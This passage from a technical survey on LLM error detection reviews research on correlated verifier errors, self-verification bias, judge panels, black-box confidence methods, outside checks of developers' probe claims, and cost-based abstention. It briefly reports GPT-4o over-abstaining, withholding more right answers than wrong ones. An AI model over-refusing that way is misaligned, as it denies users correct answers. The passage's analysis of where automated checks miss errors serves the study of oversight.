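*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives each error its own chance of fooling a check, because real errors do not divide neatly into visible and invisible ones. In one example, half of the answers are right at the start, a check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the accepted answers would be wrong after five checks and 0.0006% after ten. With the correlation included, the figures are 4.7% and 1.8%. The later checks remove fewer errors than independent checks would because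 the errors that reach them are the ones most likely to fool a check.

Developers can estimate this correlation by running the check twice on each known error. If a is the share of errors that one check accepts and a₂ is the share that both accept, the correlation is

(a₂ − a²) / (a − a²).

In the blind-spot example, both checks accept 32.8% of the errors, compared with 19.4% if they were independent, so the correlation is 0.55. The errors used to measure this must be the model's own, since a check may easily catch mistakes that a researcher invented. Even then, it is hard to measure the limit on how many errors more checks can catch, because an error with a 95% chance of passing each check will pass eight in a row about two times in three, and will then look the same as an error that always passes.

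Extra checks can also do harm, because real checks sometimes reject right answers. Han describes a case in which a check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, so the first check helps. But almost no right answer is certain to pass, while some wrong answers nearly always pass. A long enough series of checks therefore removes the right answers faster, until nearly everything that survives is wrong. These results are mathematical and were tested on simulated data, so they show what correlation can do but not how strong it is in real models.

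### Errors that a model makes every time

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such errors are by having models answer each question 16 times. The first answer used the most probable word at every step, and the other 15 involved some randomness. A mistake counted as a *self-consistent error* if all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong, and as an *inconsistent error* otherwise.

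Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on trivia and science questions, meaning wrong answers that change when the model is sampled again. The number of self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about the same or rose slightly with size. Larger models therefore had a greater share of errors that repeated sampling cannot reveal.

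The researchers then tested how well several methods separated each kind of error from right answers. The next table shows the AUROC averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and both sets of questions. *Semantic entropy* is a form of sampling consistency that measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning. The probes read the model's activations after it had answered.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
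|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

On self-consistent errors, semantic entropy went from one of the best methods to worse than guessing. The definition of these errors almost guarantees this, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed, while the samples for some correctly answered questions disagreed. The results for P(True) and the probes are more informative because these methods don't count agreement. They also did worse on self-consistent errors, which supports the idea that one false belief affects several signals at once. The probes still did much better than chance, so the activations held some evidence of error even when every answer agreed.

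Tan and colleagues found that other models often did not share these errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This is encouraging for using one model to check another, but Llama3.1-70B is five times larger and may have answered more of the questions correctly. The 9.6% figure also excludes questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer only some of the time.

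The researchers used this difference between models to build a *cross-model probe*. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe on the second model's activations estimates whether the answer is wrong. The final score is

(1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂,

where s₁ is the score from the first model's probe, s₂ is the score from the second model's, and λ is a weight chosen on separate questions. On self-consistent errors, adding the second model raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes were trained and tested on the same set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when the sets differed. The method needs the second model to read the answer only once, so it costs much less than collecting many answers from both models.

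A further test varied the second model while Qwen2.5-7B answered the science questions. Its own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors.

| Second model | Same family as Qwen2.5-7B? | Second model's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama3.2-3B | No | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama3.1-70B | No | 0.874 | 0.879 |

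Changing the second model's family improved the combined score by about 0.01, while replacing a small second model with a large one improved it by about 0.03. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave the first model's probe zero weight. Much of the benefit therefore came from using a more capable second model, and without margins of error it is unclear whether the family made any difference.

### Why models accept their own mistakes

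If shared ignorance causes blind spots, a model should be especially likely to accept its own errors, even when it does not know that it made them. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six small open models that can read images. For images from five medical collections, the models answered questions such as which organ a scan showed or where an abnormality was. Each model then judged its own answers in a new conversation, and on average the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

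Because a lenient judge would accept many wrong answers regardless of who wrote them, the researchers had every model judge the wrong answers of all six, without telling it which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were, they found that the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the judge had written it. A judge that would accept half of comparable errors by other models would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

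Even when the models solved the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79.0% of the new answers matched the old error or were compatible with it. The models were evidently not just agreeing with whatever the prompt proposed. In another test, the researchers replaced each image with a similar one, and the models repeated 66.4% of their mistaken approvals and 70.4% of their correct ones. Many verdicts therefore did not depend on the details of the particular image.

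A check worked better when it asked about something narrower than the original question. Jin and colleagues had the model answer again, identify how the old and new answers differed visually, and check the image for that difference without seeing either answer. If the answers placed an abnormality in different lungs, for example, the model would report only which side it was on. The old answer was accepted only if this observation supported it. The method reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from over 70% to 39.5%, using the same model throughout.

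The improvement suggests that part of a blind spot can come from how the model is asked to check an answer, since it could sometimes detect errors it had missed. But the average of its acceptance rate for right answers and its rejection rate for wrong ones was still only 61.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Medical images may also be unusually hard. In a smaller comparison, models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones.

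Mistaken approval can also leave wrong answers uncorrected when a system uses the verdict to decide whether to revise an answer. In a five-round loop, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong and approved. The models corrected at most 5.9% of them, and average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

### The same answer from a different author

A model's confidence in an answer can also rise merely because the answer appears to be its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models an MMLU question with one of its four options given as the answer. They placed the option either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. They repeated this for all four options, so the answers attributed to the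 model included ones it would not have chosen.

With all three methods, models were more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for a stated percentage, and 26.8 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The effect also appeared on mathematical word problems and on questions about common misconceptions. The well-known tendency of models to agree with their users would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead.

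Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Changing the apparent author therefore removed only part of the overconfidence.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. This requires only a change to the prompt and works with any chat model. On MMLU, it reduced calibration error by 9.8 to 26.1 points on average, depending on the method. The study does not report AUROCs, so it is unclear how much the change helps identify wrong answers. There is some sign that it does help, because presenting an answer as the model's own instead of the user's raised confidence most visibly for wrong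 options that the models rated near zero when the user seemed to have given them.

Shared ignorance cannot explain this attribution effect on confidence, because changing the apparent author does not change what the model knows about the subject. In the medical experiment, the judges were not told who had written each answer, so attribution is an unlikely explanation there, although a model might recognise its own wording.

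The two causes also need different remedies. Presenting "Sydney" as the user's answer may lower the model's confidence from 95% to 80%, but it cannot supply the fact that the capital is Canberra. It should help most when the model already has the knowledge to reject the answer, which seems to be common. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their answers, but caught the same errors when these came from outside.

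### A different model is not an independent one

Correcting a model's false belief requires information that the model lacks. Another company's model could supply it, but may have learned the same misconception, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. The two models would then be wrong on the same questions, even if the companies shared no code or staff.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested more than 350 models to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, the wrong answers matched about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually ten options, the rate was 42.3%,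 compared with 12.7% for random choices.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, the researchers' regression implies a match rate of about 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy. A user who replaces both the answering and checking models with stronger ones will see fewer errors, but the checker may share a larger proportion of the remaining errors.

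Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the overlap. Question writers often include one tempting wrong option, and models whose errors are otherwise unrelated may still choose it. Strong models also get most questions with correct answer keys right, so a larger share of their remaining errors are on questions whose official answer is wrong.

The 60% figure is consistent with the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% also counts questions that the second model got right. The second model is useful as a check because of the questions it gets right. When both models are wrong, as in the 60% figure, the second will often approve the first model's mistake.

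The same problem limits panels of models that vote on whether answers are right. If n judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, a standard statistical formula gives the number of independent judges that would supply the same amount of evidence:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in a thousand. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the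 time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these shared errors may be disputes over the correct label, because the reference was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But grouping the items by how much people disagreed explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

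Other panels show similar losses. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models were worth 3.5 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product descriptions for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6. The correlation there was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Choosing a judge from another family therefore helps more than rewording the prompt for the same one, but judges from different families are still far from independent.

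### What a second model adds

Since the errors overlap only partly, a second model can catch some that the first one misses. How much this helps depends on the alternative, because a second review by the first model might catch them too. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the two options on a set of 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The reviewers were Claude in a new conversation, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models.

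A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than a single review by Claude, but only 41.2% of the errors that either model found were found by both. Together, one review from each model caught 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude caught 42.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of its advantage over two Claude reviews may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from the two models finding different errors. The smallest Gemini model was no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

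Song could not verify the records of Claude's reviews and excluded one run because its findings might not have been genuine model output. The study is also a weak test for blind spots, because the planted errors are not ones Claude would make itself. If Claude is more likely to overlook its own mistakes, as the medical experiment suggests for other models, a second model could help more in practice than it did here.

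A second model can also answer the question independently instead of reviewing the first answer. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) first estimated how well the agreement among one model's own answers could, at best, predict its errors. They did this by training a small neural network on the full pattern of agreement. Existing consistency methods already performed close to that estimated limit, so a better way of measuring agreement would add little.

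Comparing the model's answers with those of a second model raised this limit, in some cases even when the second model was weaker. A weighted average of the two kinds of agreement did almost as well as the neural network. The improvement fits the blind-spot arithmetic, since the second model provides evidence that more samples from the first cannot.

To save money, Xue and colleagues proposed calling the second model only when the first model's answers agree moderately. The system accepts answers with high agreement and flags those with low agreement. This is sensible if most errors are inconsistent, but it lets self-consistent errors reach the user. A developer who worries about confident mistakes should use part of the budget to check some of the high-agreement answers.

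The second model must also be good enough to recognise the first one's mistakes. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had GPT-4o mini check solutions to school-level word problems without seeing the correct answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, but 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. The checker was the same each time, so the rate probably rose because the larger model's mistakes were subtler. A checker can therefore miss a larger share of mistakes just because the answering model improves, even if the two models share no false beliefs.

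Stronger checkers caught more errors but also rejected some correct solutions. On hard competition problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong solutions, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. However, GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all the solutions when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about one in seven of the correct ones.

GPT-4.1 did much worse on more advanced work. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians marked every step in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent olympiad-level problems. The weaker checkers approved nearly every step. Judging from its published scores, GPT-4.1 approved about 98% of the right steps but caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. GPT-5 did far better, with an average accuracy of 86.5% over right and wrong steps. A model that checks school problems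 well may therefore still be a poor check on harder work such as proofs.

### Blind spots in the graded record

Because an assessor learns from a model's past results, it can predict errors caused by the model's false beliefs, which the model can't find by checking itself. If a model always miscounts the days between dates in a leap year, its confidence may stay high and its repeated answers may agree, but graded results will show the failures.

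An assessor that has learned a model's record can predict its failures only when they form a pattern that the assessor can detect in the questions. Suppose a model knows the capitals of 95% of countries but has a false belief about Australia's. An assessor that has learned the model's record on capitals will give the question about Australia a 95% chance of success, because nothing in the wording distinguishes it from the questions the model gets right. A larger record would help only if it included this question or others that depend on the same belief.

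The closest test of graded training comes from Tan and colleagues, who trained probes on graded answers that included self-consistent errors. The probes detected these errors better than every untrained method did, but less well than they detected inconsistent errors. This gap was larger when the probes had trained on a different set of questions. The probes read the model's activations, so they may have inherited some of its false beliefs. None of these studies tested a question-only assessor separately on self-consistent errors.

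A correctness model, which also reads the answer, can catch an isolated false belief if it has learned the correct fact. The predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained seemed to rely heavily on such knowledge, but as a language model it could have learned some of the same misconceptions as the models it judged. The cross-model experiment also suggests that an outside model's knowledge matters. Its small second models, with 3 billion parameters, were slightly worse when used alone than Qwen2.5-7B's own probe, so being a different model did not make up for their more limited knowledge.

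Errors in the grades also create blind spots for outside predictors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong, and on seven of these at least 36 chose the same wrong option. The study traced some of this agreement to flaws in the test. An assessor trained on grades from a flawed answer key learns to predict failure where the models were right, and testing it against the same key counts those predictions as correct.

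The opposite mistake, marking a wrong answer as correct, is more dangerous. A language model that grades without a reference answer may do this when it shares the misconception, and the assessor then learns to predict that such answers are right. Kim and colleagues simulated this by treating one model's answers as the correct ones. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared errors as correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

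Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the grader accepts half of its 30 wrong answers. The record then shows 85 successes. An assessor that learns this record perfectly will predict an average success rate of 85%, and a test with labels from the same grader will find no calibration error. Rajput and colleagues observed a similar gap between recorded and actual accuracy in a system that used GPT-4o mini to approve a smaller model's answers and repeatedly retrained the smaller model on corrections. The error rate stayed near 3% according to the checker, but ranged from 14% to 32% when measured against the correct answers. This result comes from a single series of training runs.

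Graders that have a reference answer are much safer, because they only have to compare two texts. Tan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B this way, and a manual review of 300 grades found one disagreement. In the medical study by Jin and colleagues, an expert agreed with 98 of 100 grades. Both reviews tested whether the grader applied the reference correctly, not whether the reference was true.

A developer can look for the remaining blind spots by having experts check answers that the model, the second model and the assessor all rated as very likely to be right. Sampling from all answers is less efficient, because at least one of the three will already have flagged most of the errors the experts find. Even if the experts find no mistakes, they need to check about 300 randomly chosen answers from this group for the developer to be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%.

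## What can be measured with text only, with token probabilities and with full access

That expert check uses only the text of questions and answers, so anyone who can get answers from a model can run it. The other confidence signals available depend on what else the developer provides.

| Access | Who has it | What it makes possible | Cost of one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Every customer | Stated confidence, agreement between answers, assessors, correctness models | One short reply for stated confidence, 10 to 20 more answers for agreement, one run of a separate predictor for the rest |
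| Token probabilities | The developer, and customers whose provider returns them | The probability of the answer, P(True) | Nothing extra for the answer's probability, one short call for P(True) |
| Full access | The developer, and anyone who runs an open model | Probes, P(IK), scores based on attention, experiments that alter activations | Very little computation for a probe once the model is running |

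Each access level includes the signals of the levels above it in the table. An evaluator under contract has whatever access the contract grants, which could be a customer's account or a supervised session on the developer's machines.

Methods also differ in how many graded answers they need, from about 160 for a simple probe to more than 30,000 for Pinocchio. Stated confidence, agreement and P(True) need graded answers only for checking or recalibration.

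### Token probabilities from closed models

Providers decide whether to return token probabilities, and their policy can change from one model to the next. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) noted in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* that GPT-4 and Claude-v1.3 did not offer them in November 2023. Researchers at Google DeepMind later used GPT-4o's token probabilities in an experiment on abstention. In July 2026, Kale used only stated confidence for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but that does not show whether token probabilities were available. A developer who plans to use token probabilities should test the exact model and settings first, and have a text-only method ready in case the next version does not return them.

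Reasoning models raise a further problem, because the probability of the final answer no longer measures how sure the model was about the question. Such a model writes a chain of reasoning r before its answer a, and the provider may hide the reasoning. The chance that the model gives answer a to question q is

P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) P(a | q, r),

where the sum covers every chain the model might write. The final answer's token probabilities give only P(a | q, r), for the one chain it did write. Suppose half of the possible chains conclude that the answer is 12 and half that it is 15, and the model then copies its conclusion with 99% probability. Every answer will appear 99% certain, although a second attempt would contradict it half the time.

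After a model reasons, the probability of its answer can still carry some information about whether the answer is right, as it did in the experiment by Damani and colleagues. *PiCSAR* (2025) tested this on open Qwen and Llama models by fitting regressions that predict correctness from the answer's log-probability. For Qwen3-14B, the odds of being right roughly doubled when the answer's probability was about 2.7 times higher. But if nearly all answers have probabilities between 95% and 100%, the same slope implies that their odds of being right differ by at most 4%.

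### What more access adds without graded answers

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 methods for estimating a model's confidence, which need different levels of access to the model. The tests used Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. The models answered short factual questions, wrote long factual answers, worked from a supplied document, and responded to questions about things that do not exist. Methods that measure agreement between answers used ten answers per prompt.

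The table gives the best average AUROC for each type of signal on the first three tasks. Some methods in the attention and activations column also use token probabilities.

| Task | Agreement, text only | Token probabilities | Attention or activations | Length of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Long factual answers | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
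| Answers based on a document | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Text alone matched the best white-box method on short answers and slightly beat it on long ones. The best method based on token probabilities also needed ten answers to reach 0.75 on short questions. With a single answer, the best score was 0.72, from *claim-conditioned probability*. At each step, this method takes the ten most probable tokens and uses a separate model to sort them into those that agree with the chosen token and those that contradict it. It then measures how much of the probability lies on the tokens that agree. For short factual questions, token probabilities therefore mainly reduce the number of answers that need to be generated.

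Agreement was nearly useless for answers based on a document, possibly because it describes how the model responds to a prompt in general, while human annotators had marked errors in one stored answer. To get token probabilities for these stored answers, the researchers ran each one back through the model that wrote it. Anyone with the weights can do this years later, but a customer without them must save the probabilities when the model answers. How well the probabilities predicted errors varied greatly by model. The total log-probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.76 for Mistral, 0.63 for the larger Llama and only 0.53 for the smaller Llama.

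Attention scores did best on this task, but on average they were no better than counting tokens. The leading score adds up how little attention each token gives to itself, so it tends to grow with the length of the text. Length was a good predictor because longer answers contained more errors. For the larger Llama model, 27% of the shortest fifth of answers contained an unsupported claim, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Counting tokens gave an AUROC of 0.75 for that model, and the attention score gave 0.69. The attention score did help among answers of similar length, where its AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 and token counts were close to chance.

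On questions about things that do not exist, the three text-only methods that did best on long answers had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.48. A model can accept a false premise in all ten of its answers, so agreement among them does not reveal the error. Claim-conditioned probability, which requires token probabilities, reached 0.73. Answer length alone reached 0.70 here too, so a customer without token probabilities could have gained most of that improvement by counting words.

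This comparison understates what full access can offer, because none of the 46 methods was a probe trained on graded answers. Some methods used activations to measure how far an answer was from typical ones, without using grades. Two of these were among the five worst methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that false answers need not have unusual activations, since the same model produces both true and false answers.

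Some of the best evidence that full access helps comes from Tan and colleagues, whose probes detected self-consistent errors much better than token probabilities did. However, the probes were trained on graded answers as well as activations, so the labels may explain part of the advantage. Seo and colleagues found only a small gain from adding a probe to token probabilities on new subjects.

The models that Agnimo and colleagues tested were also weak. The smaller Llama model got 1,637 of its 1,767 graded short answers wrong, so the methods may rank differently on a frontier model that makes few mistakes.

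### Counting answers in place of token probabilities

A customer without token probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly. Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, put each multiple-choice question to six small open models 20 times and used the share of replies choosing each option as its probability p. They then computed the *entropy*,

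−Σ p log p,

which is zero when all the replies agree and highest when they are spread evenly. If 14 replies choose A, 4 choose B and 2 choose C, the entropy is 0.80.

Because the models were open, Yang and Liu could compare this with the entropy of the real token probabilities. The table gives the average AUROCs. MedMCQA and MedQA contain medical questions.

| Questions | Token probabilities | 20 replies |
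|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.661 | 0.673 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| MedMCQA | 0.618 | 0.626 |
| MedQA | 0.599 | 0.598 |

Counting replies worked about as well as reading the probabilities. Its small leads may be due to chance or to the researchers' choice to grade the most frequent reply. They probably do not mean that counting is better, because with enough replies the share of each reply would settle at its token probability. Twenty replies also give a coarse estimate. A model that gives its answer a 90% probability will produce 20 identical replies about 12% of the time, and will then look the same as a model that gives it 99.9%.

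Each reply in this test was a single token, so the extra replies took little compute. For a reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens per attempt, 20 replies would take 100,000 tokens. But each reply would follow a new chain of reasoning, so 20 replies would almost certainly reveal the split between 12 and 15, which the final token probabilities do not show.

### Follow-up questions and other cheap signals

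A developer with some graded answers can combine several weak signals to predict whether a new answer is correct. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025), Sam, Finzi and Kolter ask the model follow-up questions about its confidence or belief in an answer it has just given, and record the probability of "yes" for each. A linear classifier trained on the graded answers learns how much weight to give each probability. The questions can run in parallel, so adding more causes little delay.

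Sam, Finzi and Kolter call their method black-box, but it needs the probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens. To estimate these probabilities from text alone, a developer would have to ask each follow-up question several times and count how often the model answers yes. Asking ten questions ten times each would take 100 short calls for every answer being assessed. Numerical self-ratings, such as those Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected for effort and ability, don't require this repetition because the model writes each rating as text.

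*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) tested a classifier that does not use the model's self-assessment. A model answered each of 100 questions four times, and the most common answer counted as its final answer. The classifier received seven signals, including how many of the four answers agreed, how long they were, and whether the final answer matched the one the model gave with randomness turned off.

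The classifier had an AUROC of 0.833. Of the 50 answers it rated highest, 47 were right. Of the next 25, 6 were right, compared with 9 of the lowest 25. The classifier therefore identified a half in which most answers were right, but it could not rank the other half. The study used cross-validation on the same 100 questions and says the result needs to be confirmed on new data.

### Borrowing confidence from an open model

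Researchers can use an open model's probabilities in place of a closed model's. Shrivastava and colleagues had GPT-4 answer questions from 12 datasets, then gave the same questions to another model whose probabilities they could read, and used those probabilities as an estimate of GPT-4's confidence. On 9 of the 12 datasets, this worked better than asking GPT-4 how confident it was, even though the other model was often weaker.

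Combining borrowed and stated confidence worked best on all 12 datasets, with an average score of 84.6%, compared with 80.5% for stated confidence alone. Random guessing scores above 70% on this scale, so these scores are not AUROCs. Judging by the trivia results of Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence also seems to have improved since 2023, which makes it a stronger alternative to borrowed confidence.

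Borrowing works to the extent that the same questions are hard for both models. It gives a false warning when the closed model has learned a fact that the open model has not, and this should happen more often as the gap between them grows.

*Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction* (2024) also uses the frontier model's results to train a predictor. A developer runs each question through a smaller open model and trains a classifier on that model's activations to predict whether the frontier model will answer correctly. The paper reports high prediction accuracy on factual questions. The classifier is in effect an assessor with a richer description of the question, and it needs only gradable answers from the frontier model.

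This result fits the later finding by Ashuach and colleagues that another model's activations work about as well as the target's own on full test sets. But a small model may not represent a research-level problem well enough to show whether a frontier model can solve it.

*Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) avoids the need to grade answers by training a small model to predict the large model's confidence instead of its correctness. The developer runs the large model once on a sample of questions, computes the entropy of its outputs and sorts the questions into bins from low to high entropy. The small model then learns to predict the bin from the question alone, so a system can use its estimate to decide whether to call the large model. But if the large model is confidently wrong about some subject, the small one will learn to predict high confidence there.

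### A small model that imitates the closed one

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, trained an open model to imitate a closed one, then used the open model's confidence to estimate the closed model's uncertainty.

1. Collect 100 prompts, half from the task of interest and half from general conversations. Put each one to the closed model repeatedly and keep the ten answers that agree best with one another.
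2. Fine-tune a small open model on these 1,000 answers. Meanwhile, train a second network to tell the imitations from the originals, and penalise the small model when the network succeeds.
3. When the closed model answers a new question, run the question and answer through the imitator. At each token, record the imitator's *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities.
4. Turn the logits into a reliability score for the answer.

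The score combines two kinds of uncertainty. Kang and colleagues describe *aleatoric* uncertainty as the kind that comes from ambiguity in the data, and *epistemic* uncertainty as the kind that comes from a lack of knowledge. Cui and colleagues take the K highest logits at a token, replace any negative ones with zero, and call the results α₁ to α_K. They measure aleatoric uncertainty by how evenly these values are spread, and epistemic uncertainty by

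K / Σ(αₖ + 1),

which is high when all the logits are low. For example, logits of 10 and 9 produce the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 1, namely 73% and 27%. But the epistemic uncertainty is 0.10 for the first pair and 0.40 for the second. The final score multiplies the two kinds of uncertainty at each token and averages the products over the least reliable tokens.

With GPT-4 as the closed model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the imitator, the AUROC was 0.808 on TruthfulQA, 0.699 on biomedical questions and 0.689 on trivia. The best methods that compare several GPT-4 answers reached 0.661, 0.658 and 0.576 on the same three sets. Once trained, the imitator also needs only one GPT-4 answer per question.

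Little of this success came from training the Llama model to imitate GPT-4. On TruthfulQA, the model already had an AUROC of 0.778 before that training. About four fifths of its lead over the agreement methods therefore came from running GPT-4's answer through a small open model. The main comparison left out GPT-4's stated confidence, which requires fewer resources than any of these methods.

Cui and colleagues repeated the test with two open target models, Llama 2 70B and Qwen3-32B, to compare the imitator with scores computed from the target's own logits or probabilities. The imitator did better in five of six cases. The exception was trivia with Qwen3-32B, where the logit-based score achieved 0.752 and the imitator 0.694. None of the methods learned from graded answers, so the result shows that a text-only imitator can beat simple white-box formulas, but not that it can beat a trained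 probe.

### What an outside evaluator can build and check

An evaluator with ordinary access to a model, even a closed one, can grade its answers and build an assessor for it without further cooperation from the developer. The question-only predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained needed only graded results from the target model. With the text of the answers, the evaluator can also train a correctness model.

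Fitting a probe to a model requires its weights, or activations supplied by someone who has them, so outsiders may be unable to test a closed model's probe without the developer's help. If a developer claims that a probe detects its model's errors with an AUROC of 0.90, an evaluator can check this figure without seeing the weights by writing new questions and keeping the reference answers private. The developer returns an answer and a probe score for each question, and the evaluator grades the answers. The developer should return every score, not only the average, because a good average can hide a subject on which the probe fails.

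The precision of this test depends mainly on how many mistakes the model makes. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the margin of error on an AUROC of 0.90 is roughly 0.04. A model that makes only ten mistakes would need a much larger or harder test.

Even a successful test would not show that the scores came from the model's activations, since the developer could have produced them with a text classifier or a second model. To check the white-box part of the claim, an outsider would need the developer to disclose:

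- the exact version of the model, the prompt format and the settings, including reasoning effort
- the layer and token that the probe reads, along with the probe's weights and threshold
- the training questions, their grades and the grading method, so that the evaluator can look for errors and for overlap with the test
- how many layers and probes the developer tried, and which questions it used to choose among them
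- the activations for the evaluator's own questions, or a supervised session in which the evaluator can record them

A token's activations at one layer are a list of numbers, often a few thousand, so a developer could supply them without handing over the model. The evaluator would have to trust that the numbers came from the model customers use. A supervised session would reduce that problem, but it requires more of the developer's time and closer access to its systems.

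An evaluator who has the training questions and grades can also train a text-based predictor on them and compare it with the probe. If that predictor scores 0.88 on the new questions and the probe scores 0.90, white-box access has added only 0.02, which is within the margin of error for a test with 100 mistakes.

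## Can self-assessment decide when to abstain in high-stakes use?

A system that can abstain has to turn each confidence score into an action: it shows the answer, or it withholds the answer and passes the question to someone else. How high the score must be depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs C, and abstaining costs A. An answer with a chance p of being right then costs (1 − p)C on average. The system should give the answer only when this is less than A, which means

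p > 1 − A/C.

Suppose a hospital lets a model answer staff questions about drug doses, where a wrong answer costs $1,000 on average and asking the pharmacist costs $20. The hospital should then show an answer only if its chance of being right is above 1 − 20/1,000, or 98%. An answer with a 99% chance of being right has an expected cost of $10, so the hospital should show it. At 95%, the expected cost is $50, and asking the pharmacist is cheaper. At night, when no pharmacist is on duty and a delay costs $200, the threshold for the same model drops to 80%.

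The rule works only if a score of 98% means a 98% chance of being right. If the model gives a score of 98% to answers that are right 90% of the time, each of those answers costs $100 on average, five times the price of asking. The hospital therefore has to grade a sample of the answers that pass the threshold and measure the share that are wrong, called the risk. If the scores are accurate, the risk should be no more than 2%, and usually less, because many answers will score above the 98% minimum.

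Leaving the whole decision to the model is a poor substitute for this rule. When Kumaran and colleagues let GPT-4o decide when to abstain, it withheld more right answers than wrong ones.

### Why a high AUROC can still be unsafe

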